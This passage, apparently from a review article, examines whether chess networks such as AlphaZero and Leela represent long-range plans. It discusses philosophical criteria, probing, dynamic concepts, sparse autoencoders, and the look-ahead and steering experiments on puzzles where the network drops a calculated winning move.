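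Dennett's broader view is that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies this idea to AlphaGo's policy network. The network only reacts to the current position, and a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, yet the description "it wants to win at Go" is very simple. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) objects that such predictability is necessary but not sufficient for having beliefs.

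The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book Dennett was reviewing, held that a belief or intention can cause behaviour only if the mind explicitly represents its content. In reply to the queen example, he distinguished what a system represents from the rules it follows in handling those representations. A chess program represents the board, and perhaps some rules about how the pieces move. It never consults a rule about bringing the queen out, so Fodor didn't expect to find one written down, even if the program's behaviour conforms to it. People can likewise reason logically without consulting the laws of logic.

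On Dennett's view, the network that rates each step of the minority attack highly on its own merits would have a plan, as long as attributing one to it predicted its moves well. Fodor would say that it only behaves as if it had one. Under Dennett's definition, a large collection of games could establish that Leela plans, without any look inside the network. But games alone don't show whether a future goal helps to produce the present move. The look-ahead experiments were designed to test this, so Fodor's stricter requirement is more useful for them.

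The standard shouldn't be stricter than the one we apply to people, however. De Groot points out that chess thinking is mostly non-verbal and that players can use a method intuitively without ever stating it. Similarly, a network can have a goal that doesn't resemble a sentence, as long as some state of the activations stands for the future outcome and affects the move. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that a system has only as dispositions. White may have a plan for the queenside but spend one turn dealing with a threat to the king, and a probe that finds no sign of the plan on that turn would not show that White has given it up.

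### Five criteria

The definitions fail in different ways, so it makes sense to test their useful parts separately. The table applies five criteria to the minority attack and to the mate in two with the knight on g6 and the rook on h4.

| Criterion | Minority attack | Mate in two |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstraction from move order:** the same goal supports several orders of moves | Met. White can begin with b4, a4 or a rook move. | Not met. If the rook goes to h4 first, the pawn on h7 still protects Black's king. |
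| **Goal dependence:** the moves lose their appeal when the position no longer makes the goal possible or worthwhile | If a black pawn on c6 would not be weak, b4, a4 and Rab1 should all become less attractive. | Met. With a piece on h6, the rook can't give mate, and Leela no longer favours the knight move. |
| **Causal use:** changing the network's representation of the goal changes the present move | Suppressing the representation of a weak c6 pawn should make the preparatory moves less likely. | Partly met. Patching the activations of h4 makes the knight move less likely, but nobody has made Leela prepare for a different mate. |
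| **Persistence:** the goal continues to guide moves over several turns | White pursues the goal for 20 plies or more, with other moves in between. | Hardly applies. After one reply, White only has to find a mate in one. |
| **Revision when refuted:** the player changes the moves, or the goal, when the opponent prevents them | If Black blocks with ...b5, White can look for another weakness on the queenside, as Donner did. | If the mate doesn't work, White has lost a knight and has no related goal to fall back on. |

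In the minority-attack column, the entries for goal dependence and causal use are predictions about a network that has the plan. The other entries describe what human players do.

Goal dependence and causal use are easy to confuse because both tests make a change and check whether the network chooses a different move. To test goal dependence, the researcher edits the board. A network can pass this test by recognising patterns, since a misplaced pawn disrupts the pattern as well as the goal. To test causal use, the researcher edits the network's activations and keeps the board the same. The patching experiments of Jenner and colleagues combine parts of both tests, because the replacement activations come from an altered board.

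Persistence and revision can conflict. A program that pushed its b-pawn whatever Black did would be very persistent, but it would fail as soon as Black blocked the pawn. One that chose its goal afresh every turn would adapt easily but might never finish anything. Persistence is also hard to demonstrate, since a network might return to the same goal each turn only because the position still favours it. A convincing test would use positions that suit two plans equally well, so that only the earlier moves show which plan is under way. It is a separate question whether a network with no memory of those moves could pass.

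None of the criteria sets a minimum distance, so a researcher would also have to report how many plies ahead the goal lies. Different stages of a single attack can also give different results. The pawn moves that open a file towards Black's king can meet all five criteria, since White can prepare the advance in several ways and may have to change the route if Black blocks the file. A forced mate at the end would fail the first criterion because its order of moves is fixed.

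## Do networks represent pawn structure and king safety, and are these plans?

A network can plan to give Black a weak pawn only if its activations distinguish weak pawns from healthy ones. Researchers have looked for this kind of positional knowledge mainly in AlphaZero, first in single positions and later in whole lines of play.

### Reading positional concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network trained without human games or labels such as "isolated pawn". *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether probes could still read human concepts from its activations.

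To train a probe for a concept, McGrath and colleagues needed the concept's correct value in every position. Stockfish 8, an older program that evaluates positions with hand-written rules, supplied these values for 93 concepts. Its programmers divided the rules into terms such as pawn structure, king safety and mobility, and many of the 93 concepts apply one of these terms to a particular side or stage of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and the number of isolated pawns.

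The positions came from 100,000 human games. For every concept, the researchers trained a separate probe on each of the network's 20 layers. The probe gives each of the layer's 16,384 activations a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w · z + b.

Here z is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|),

where cₙ is the concept's value in position n. The second part penalises large weights, so the probe has to rely on a small number of activations. The score on new positions is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

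The researchers repeated these tests on copies of the network saved at different points in a training run of one million steps. They also tried to predict each concept from the raw board and from the untrained network. The results show the layer and the stage of training at which each concept becomes readable.

### Which concepts were readable?

For Stockfish's total evaluation, r² was very low early in training, but it rose above 0.75 after ten layers in networks with at least 64,000 steps of training. In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) describe a similar pattern for many concepts. Probe scores were low until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first layers and usually levelled off after layer 10.

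McGrath and colleagues published the probe scores for the separate Stockfish terms as plots. They also tested how well six of the terms together predict the output of AlphaZero's value network, using

v̂ = tanh(Σ wᵢcᵢ + b),

where each cᵢ is one term, rescaled so that the weights are comparable, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material (the pieces each side has left) was the first to matter, from about 16,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats followed from about 32,000 steps, which is also when many of these concepts became readable.

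| Concept | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total evaluation | All of Stockfish's terms together | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps |
| King safety | Enemy attacks on squares near the king, and the pawns that shelter it | Helps predict AlphaZero's value from about 32,000 steps |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack | Helps predict the value from about 32,000 steps |
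| Threats | Attacks on pieces, and pieces left undefended | Helps predict the value from about 32,000 steps, but is most readable in early layers |
| Space | Safe squares behind the centre | Has a low weight and appears late in training |
| Pawn structure | Isolated, doubled and backward pawns, among others | Pawn concepts are over-represented among those that probes read badly, and the value test left this term out |

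Pawn structure, which the minority attack targets, thus has the weakest support. One concept that scored low even at its best was the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop, which matters because such pawns get in the bishop's way. But the low score may result from a limitation of the probe. McGrath and colleagues point out that there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so the penalty on the probe's weights may affect pawn concepts more. For example, if AlphaZero marks each weak pawn on the square where it stands, a probe that can use only a few activations will miss many of them.

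A high score is also hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for the total evaluation was furthest from Stockfish's figure. In all 12 positions where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. So the probe for the most general positional judgement also reflected a tactical fact about the next move.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared AlphaZero's play at different stages of training. He received random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions before he saw any of the other results. He considered king safety the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, and thought AlphaZero had learned tactics before positional play.

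McGrath and colleagues tested the second idea by having the versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones, such as the Queen's Gambit Declined. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 training steps added an estimated 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 added 152 and 123. The gains were slightly larger in the sharp openings, but this could be because the quiet ones led to more draws (58.4% against 33.8% in the second comparison), which tends to narrow the rating gap between any two players. McGrath and colleagues suggest that positional play needs a deeper search, which becomes possible only once the policy has learned to discard bad moves. If so, AlphaZero's positional skill comes partly from the search and partly from what the network has learned.

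### From a static concept to a plan

All of Stockfish's terms are static concepts, meaning that a program can compute them from a single position. Evans's minority attack shows why reading such a concept from a network is not the same as finding a plan. When Evans began with Rab1, Black had no backward pawn on c6. A perfect probe for such a pawn would have detected nothing then, or after b4, a4 and b5. It would first have detected the pawn when Black recaptured on c6 ten turns later, and by then the plan had succeeded.

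The probe reads c(sₜ), a property of the position at time t, while a goal concerns c(sₜ₊ₖ), the same property k plies later. Even reading the later value would not be enough to show that the network has a plan, because pawn structures change slowly and a probe could often predict the structure ten plies later from the current one.

The value test doesn't fill this gap, because it shows at most a lasting preference for positions where the enemy king is exposed. The same information about king safety also has many uses, such as helping White decide whether to open a file or Black decide where to castle.

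One of the concepts does concern a possible future event: whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn. It becomes easier to decode from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero looks at least one move ahead without search. This fits the later findings in Leela, but a mate threat is a highly tactical concept.

These results therefore meet none of the five criteria for a plan. They make it more likely that a network could represent a goal such as an exposed king, because the necessary information is there. But they don't show that AlphaZero uses the information, since probes detect only correlation. McGrath and colleagues considered changing the activations to test this, but warned that it could put the network into a state that never occurs in play. They also point out that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For instance, if a queen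 can't move because it shields its king from an attack, removing the possibility of capturing the queen would also change whether the king is in check.

### Comparing better and worse continuations

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that could explain a series of moves. They define a plan as "a deliberate sequence of actions optimizing for one or more relevant concepts", where "deliberate" means the sequence has a reason behind it. A concept, unlike a list of predicted moves, can stay the same across positions while the moves differ.

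AlphaZero's tree search supplies the sequences. From a starting position, it returns the line it prefers and the lines it has rejected. The researchers run the network on every position along these lines and collect the activations. They then look for one direction v in activation space that separates the preferred line from the others:

minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

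Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations for the position t plies into the preferred line. The list zₜ,ⱼ⁻ comes from the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at ply j, and T̃ is the last ply at which a rejected line may branch off. The product of v with a list of activations measures how strongly the concept is present. Minimising the size of v makes most of its entries zero, so that the concept stays simple. (A v made up only of zeros would satisfy the inequalities too, so a working program needs some rule to exclude it.)

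Suppose v stands for the activity of White's pieces. To use invented numbers, the product might be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 over three plies of the preferred line, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 over the same plies of a rejected one. The inequality then holds at every ply, so v is a candidate for why the search chose the first line. If the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

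Schut and colleagues call the result a dynamic concept. They left out pairs of lines that the search scored as nearly equal, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also used only starting positions in which two late versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

The lines were 5 or 10 plies long. Ten plies contain only five moves by each player, so the method can cover only part of a plan like the minority attack.

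### Filters for teachability and novelty

This procedure produces a large number of directions, but many apply to only one position or correspond to something players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first stage tested teachability. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the inequalities hold. They then trained a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, to copy the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes. The student was the latest version whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of cases. If the concept was useful, the student should choose the final network's top move more often on the remaining prototypes after training, and improve by more than it would after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

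The novelty filter compares human games with AlphaZero's own. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from each source and worked out a set of basic directions that make up the activations. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

The hᵢ are directions from human games, the aᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and βᵢ and γᵢ are the coefficients that minimize the error. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than human games do. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions the researchers used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters.

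Neither filter selects for strategic or long-range concepts. The novelty filter may even exclude the best-known human plans. Players have used the minority attack for generations, so human games contain many examples of it, and a direction that represented it would probably fail that filter.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. The participants were four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers don't say in the preprint which player achieved which result.

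| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. Everyone received the lesson, so there is no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The final scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. The preprint states that the results "show an improvement", while the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), uses the more cautious "suggest".

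Only the first move counted, so a player could answer correctly without finding the whole plan. In one puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move g4 and understood that White was playing on the kingside, but missed the follow-up, in which the queen goes to g2 and White slowly advances the g- and h-pawns.

### Are the examples strategic?

Several of them are clearly plans. In the example that opens both versions of the paper, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups the pieces on the other side of the board. The main line Schut and colleagues print is 15 plies long, with the first capture on the 13th. The researchers say regrouping is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, although it takes a long time and relieves the pressure on Black's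 king.

Other examples involve pawn weaknesses and show aims that a human player might have. In one, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop on g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black pushes a pawn to h6. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, but afterwards agreed that provoking the pawn was clever, because White could later use the pawn on h6 to open lines with g4 and g5. In another, White is a pawn down and advances the a-pawn from a4 to a6 to weaken Black's pawn structure.

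The bishop example also shows how closely strategy and tactics can be connected. In one important line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight on the ninth ply. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but without that pawn White is lost. Black's lasting weakness is therefore valuable to White partly because of this one tactical line, which AlphaZero's search had calculated.

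It's less clear what each direction in the network stands for. The puzzles for the concept behind the bishop move also include a pawn advance in front of White's own king, a bishop move that forces a rook into a passive position, and a defensive move that stops a pawn advance. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as a mixture of better piece placement, restriction of the opponent, and tactics. When they compared it with directions for concepts that people have labelled, its strongest links were with space and recapturing. In the journal version, they write that such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying. The detailed plans, such as "move the queen to c1 and regroup", come from reading the search's lines, not from the direction itself.

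### Do dynamic concepts meet the criteria for a plan?

The main difficulty is that an external search finds the continuations, and the researchers then give the network positions from several plies ahead. A direction that separates these positions shows that the network represents good and bad outcomes differently once it has them as input. At the starting position, all the lines share the same board and activations, so the inequalities can't show whether the network represented any of these outcomes before the first move. The 10 plies are the length of the search's line, whereas the seven plies in Cruz's experiments on Leela measure how far ahead the activations for the current board contain information.

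The teachability test partly answers this objection. The student learned to match the final network's move probabilities, which that network produces without search. So the network alone can often pick the first move of such a line, and training the student on some positions improves its choices in others. But both networks could do this by recognising the kind of position in which a move like Qc1 works, without representing where the pieces will end up.

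Dynamic concepts abstract fairly well from move order. The direction v is defined without reference to any particular move, and the same direction applies to positions with very different solutions. In the bishop example, Black can push the pawn to h6 at once or exchange knights on f3 first, and White reaches the intended set-up either way. But both lines come from the search, and the experiments didn't test whether the network represents the same goal in each.

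The closest thing to a test of causal use is an experiment with labelled concepts. The Strategic Test Suite is a collection of puzzles sorted by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. Schut and colleagues first found a direction for each theme, which gave the right order for 92% of new examples in layer 19. They then pushed the network's activations towards the direction and checked whether it solved more of that theme's puzzles. The altered activations are

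z̃ = (1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v,

where z is the original list, α controls how much of it the edit replaces and β sets the size of the added part.

The edit could increase the number of correct moves, and directions that had fitted new examples better gave larger improvements. Because the researchers changed the activations and left the board alone, this suggests that AlphaZero's policy uses information related to these strategic themes. But a theme such as "square vacancy" describes a type of puzzle, not a future position that White is trying to reach. The experiment measured only the next move, so the edit may have made the network more likely to find a typical move for the theme without giving it a goal that would guide later moves.

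The inequalities require the concept to separate the lines at every ply up to T, which looks a little like persistence, but the search chose the whole line from one starting position. To show persistence in a real game, the network would have to return to the same goal turn after turn, which Schut and colleagues did not test. They also did not test goal dependence by changing the board so that regrouping no longer helps, or revision by having the opponent prevent the regrouping. In the search's lines, White's move after Qc1 does depend on Black's reply. If Black replies with one queen move, White's queen goes to c4, and if Black moves a rook instead, White pushes the a-pawn. A search can produce these different answers by calculating each reply separately, so they are not evidence that the network itself revises a plan.

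### Sorting the features of Leela's continuations

Schut and colleagues solved a separate problem to find each concept, while Poupart (2024) tried to find many at once in a convolutional version of Leela, in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features. These features are much like the units Lin and colleagues later used to study BT4. Poupart's autoencoder is contrastive, meaning it learns from pairs.

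Both members of a pair contain the activations for the same starting position. One adds those for a later position in the preferred line, and the other adds those for a later position in an inferior line. Poupart divided the features into common ones, c, which should describe what the two lines share, and differentiating ones, d, which should describe how they differ. During training, the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations and also keep

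‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

small, where plus and minus mark the better and the worse line. The first part is zero when the common features have the same values in both. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the second part is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both. If White's attack on the king exists only in the better line, for example, a d-feature should represent it.

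The separation worked poorly. Poupart trained a probe to predict from the features whether a position came from a better or a worse line. It scored 0.537 with the common features, 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.578 with both, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5 if the two kinds of line are equally frequent. Poupart states that the common features did better than the differentiating ones, which contradicts the published scores. Of the common features, 153 were almost never active. Of the differentiating features, 119 were active more than 10% of the time, so these can hardly have been specific to one idea.

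Poupart interpreted two hand-picked features by looking at the positions that activated them most. One seems to concern protection. In one position it is active on a king, on a traditionally safe square for the king and on the path between them. This feature is related to king safety and might contribute to a slow defensive plan. The other seems to concern tactical threats by rooks, and its examples are a rook move that gives check and a rook that can capture a knight.

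The paper's taxonomy groups the features automatically. A clustering program joins features that tend to be active in the same places, then joins those groups into larger ones to form a tree. Some clusters appeared, but many features belonged to none. The branches have no names such as "attack on the king" or "pressure on a weak pawn", so a person would have to examine each group to find out whether it had a strategic meaning. Poupart didn't alter any features to see whether Leela's moves changed, and this method, like that of Schut and colleagues, starts from positions that a search has supplied. Researchers can use it to look for candidates, but it provides little evidence for any of the criteria so far.

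### Features in the Chessformer networks

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer design. They used it to strengthen the Leela Chess Zero engine and to build Maia-3, the network that models human play and that Litman studied. Like the Leela network in the look-ahead experiments, the design has a separate set of activations for each square.

The networks contain many features that people can interpret. Monroe and colleagues report well-known concepts, such as forks and pins, and less familiar patterns that capture meaningful differences between positions. Forks and pins are tactical, as are most of the units that Lin and colleagues described in BT4. A fork or pin is also a property of the current board, so on its own it is no closer to a plan than the concepts that probes detect in AlphaZero.

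The design does respond to some slower features of the game. When an attention head compares two squares, it adds two scores, one based on what stands on the squares and one based on how the squares relate geometrically. The network recalculates the geometric score for every position. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The first score favors important pieces, the second favors squares a rook's move away, and their sum directs the attention of the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5.

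Monroe and colleagues found that the geometric part adapts mainly to features of the whole position, such as whether the game is in the opening, middlegame or endgame, and much less to where individual pieces stand. They chose a flexible design partly because fixed pawn structures weaken the connections between distant squares. The network can therefore process the same board geometry differently at different stages of a game. This would be useful for strategy, but a network could adjust to the stage the game has already reached without representing a goal.

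## What happens when a calculated line conflicts with a positional preference?

Look-ahead and positional knowledge can favour different moves. For example, a sacrifice may force mate in a position where general rules about material and king safety would favour a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues studied such conflicts in the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, but in its original form, which takes the game history as input. They found thousands of puzzles in which the winning move ranks first at an earlier layer but below another, usually safer move in the output. This pattern could suggest, but does not prove, that strategic preferences take priority over tactics in Leela.

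### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens shows what a network's output would be if one of its earlier layers were the last. (A logit is the raw score an option gets before the network turns the scores into probabilities.) Du used a similar method on Leela Zero, and *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* applies it to Maia-3.

In many transformers, each layer simply adds its results to the activations, so a researcher can skip the later layers and go straight to the final step. Leela also rescales the activations after every addition. Each layer computes

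h′ = Norm(κh + A(h)), then h″ = Norm(κh′ + F(h′)).

Here h is the list of activations that enters the layer, and κ is a constant of about 2.34. A is the attention step, F is the feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, and Norm is the rescaling step. To read a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set A and F to zero in all later layers but keep the rescaling. The final step of the policy network then turns the result into a probability for every legal move.

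When these readings played against one another as if each were a separate program, their ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to 993 at layer 5, changed little up to layer 10, and then climbed to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. (The 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14.) Up to about layer 12, the ranking of moves has little in common with the final one, so Leela's later layers do more than strengthen an early choice.

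In the puzzle with the knight on g6 and the rook mate on h4, for example, the reading at layer 4 gives 69.4% to a rook move that attacks Black's queen and 0.1% to the knight sacrifice. The sacrifice first becomes the top move at layer 9, with 14.7%, and reaches 53.1% at layer 12. It drops to 33.2% at layer 13, where a quiet pawn move rises, and ends at 70.7%. The sacrifice gains probability in roughly the same layers where Jenner and colleagues found information moving from h4 to g6.

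### Forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, the correct first move does not recover from its late drop in probability. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the most probable at some earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess collection for difficult puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, so that the first move was the only one it got wrong. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

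The table shows four of their examples. The last column gives Stockfish's evaluation after Leela's move, in pawns, from Leela's point of view.

| Winning move | Highest probability before the last layer | Final probability | Leela's choice | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, mate in two | 88.3% (layer 12) | 5.8% | Queen to c8, 37.0% | −4.87 |
| Rook takes on g7, winning the queen | 82.7% (layer 10) | 31.6% | King to f1, 53.0% | −2.47 |
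| Rook takes on g4, winning material | 88.0% (layer 10) | 12.1% | Rook to f1 with check, 40.4% | −0.05 |
| Queen takes on b1, mate in two | 62.9% (layer 0) | 36.0% | Pawn to b5, 36.1% | −4.12 |

In the first puzzle, Leela passes up a forced mate for a move that leaves it almost five pawns behind. In the third, it gives up a win for an equal position. In the fourth, the solution comes a close second, so "forgotten" can also describe a near tie.

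The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles. The correct first move gives check in 76.9% of them and captures something in 77.9%, yet Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%. This is partly because the filter favours sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

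Leela's value network seems to rate moves differently from the policy. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. But the researchers had to play each move on the board before getting these forecasts. Before any move is played in forgotten puzzles, the value network gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the forecast rises to 75.6%.

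The policy and value networks therefore both miss the win at the moment of choice. Sandmann and colleagues tested how well they agree by using the relation

V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) V(s after m),

where V is the forecast winning chance for the player to move in the puzzle, π(m) is the policy's probability for move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. The right-hand side averages 23.0% in forgotten puzzles, close to the direct forecast of 21.6%. More than half of it comes from the small probability that the policy still gives the correct move. So it would be too strong to say that Leela knows it is winning and plays something else.

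### Is the look-ahead still working?

A layer could also pick the winning move by accident, because early layers favour captures and many of these solutions begin with one. In both mating puzzles in the table, the queen capture is already the top choice at layer 0, where Leela can hardly have calculated a line.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Activation patching gave the same pattern as before, with the target square of the third ply losing its importance after layer 11. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the correct move's lower starting probability.

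They then zeroed the one weight in L12H12 that carries information from the third-ply square to the first-ply square. The log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about what Jenner and colleagues had found in solved ones. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this weight had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the first puzzle in the table, removing it lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of four other heads identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, two behaved similarly and two had no visible effect.

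Probes could identify the third ply with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these may simply be harder to decode.

These results show that Leela still represents the right continuation and that this information still raises the probability of the right move. To test whether it also put the move on top in the first place, the researchers took the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still leads at layer 13. They cut the connection in L12H12 and the corresponding one in head L13H3. The correct move lost its lead in 32.2% of the puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut a different strong connection in each head.

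The 32.2% figure is probably an underestimate, since the information may also travel by other routes. But it still leaves many puzzles in which simpler rules could have produced the solution. The claim that Leela calculates the right move and then discards it is well supported for some forgotten puzzles and less well supported for the rest.

### The shift from attack to safety

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and loses that rank only in the final feed-forward step.

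Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, the same ones that McGrath and colleagues had tried to read from AlphaZero with probes. Here the researchers asked which terms each layer's favoured moves tend to improve. For a concept c and a layer ℓ, the concept preference is

Δc(ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) [c(s′) − c(s)],

where s is the position before move m, s′ is the position after it, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the logit lens gives m at layer ℓ. The sum is the average change in the concept if one picked moves according to that layer's probabilities.

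Suppose a position has two legal moves, with invented numbers for their effects. A sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 20 points, and a king move raises it by 30. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the king move 30%, its preference for king safety is the probability-weighted average of these changes, −5. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is +15.

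The researchers calculated this for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. In the early and middle layers, the preferred moves tend to expose the enemy king and create threats. Over the last few layers, the preference shifts towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the output, all four preferences have similar values. These values aren't strictly comparable between concepts, because many concepts are zero in a large share of positions, so the trend over the layers is more informative.

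### Steering Leela towards risk

A shift in ordinary positions doesn't prove that a preference for safety causes the failures in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while Leela computes its move:

h̃ = h + βnv.

The unit vector v is the direction that, on average, most increases the full network's preference for a concept. The number n is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and β sets the strength of the change. A negative β makes the concept less important.

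The best setting reduced the importance of the opponent's threats at layer 13 and raised the share of solved puzzles in the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions helped much less. To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers repeatedly chose the strength of the change on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half.

With steering at one fixed strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that also appeared in the general set. These results are strong evidence that the change in activations affects the cause of many of these failures. Steering at layer 2 also worked, but about three quarters of the resulting gain in log-odds arose only in the final layer, so the early change acted mainly by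 weakening the late override.

However, the setting at layer 13 also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering must do more than recover a solution that Leela had already found. It may simply make aggressive moves more likely, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often aggressive.

The researchers considered a version of this objection. A "safety" direction might just lower the probability of captures, checks and sacrifices, and one of these starts the solution in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Concepts more closely tied to these moves did tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related concepts steered better than this link would predict. The exception was the player's own king safety, which was only slightly above the prediction and helped only in the last layers. The results are therefore stronger for threats and for attacks on the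 enemy king than for the player's own king safety.

### Would training have rewarded the winning move?

Leela's policy learns to match the visit counts of a search, so it might reject the sacrifice because the search would have too. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate Leela's training games.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
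|---|---|---|
| Average share of the search's visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of the correct move at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles in which layer 13 is closer to the search than the output is | 77.5% | 7.3% |

Training on the forgotten puzzles would have pushed Leela strongly towards the correct move, so these are errors under its own training objective. The researchers think such positions probably never came up in training. The last layer makes the policy worse on forgotten puzzles but better on nearly all the solved ones, and it adds about 600 rating points in play. A tendency to avoid sacrifices makes sense as a general rule, since most sacrifices in ordinary positions lose material for nothing.

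In a match, the engine's search usually corrects the mistake. When limited to eight positions, the engine finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 800 positions it does so in 97.8%. A policy read from layer 13 does better on these puzzles at every search limit, reaching 75.3% with eight positions. The search can recover because the value network rates the position as winning once the sacrifice has been played.

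### Is this strategy overriding tactics?

The experiments don't support the idea that Leela declines the sacrifice to pursue a slower plan, even though king safety is a strategic concern and Sandmann and colleagues describe the replacement moves as positional. Concept preference only compares the board before and after a single move, without even the opponent's reply.

Such a measure does not count preparatory moves, like Evans's Rab1 and a4 in the minority attack. But a king move that only avoids possible checks would immediately improve the king-safety term, even if it were not part of a plan.

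Steering has a similar limit. The researchers average the direction over thousands of positions and add the same average to all 64 squares. This can make Leela more or less cautious in general, but it doesn't specify a goal such as a weak pawn on c6 or an open h-file, which depends on the position and on particular squares.

Steering comes closer than probing to testing causal use, but it changes a lasting preference, which a program can have without any plan. The experiments also score moves in short puzzle lines, so they can't show whether Leela would follow a safe move with others that serve the same aim. In the examples where the safe move leaves Leela several pawns behind, it is hard to see what longer-term aim the move could serve, and caution is enough to explain the choice.

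In these failures, a positional preference overrides information about a move two plies later. The researchers can measure that preference from the next position alone. It reaches no further ahead than the information it overrides and, as far as the measurements show, less far. The failures are therefore not conflicts between a long-range plan and short-range look-ahead.

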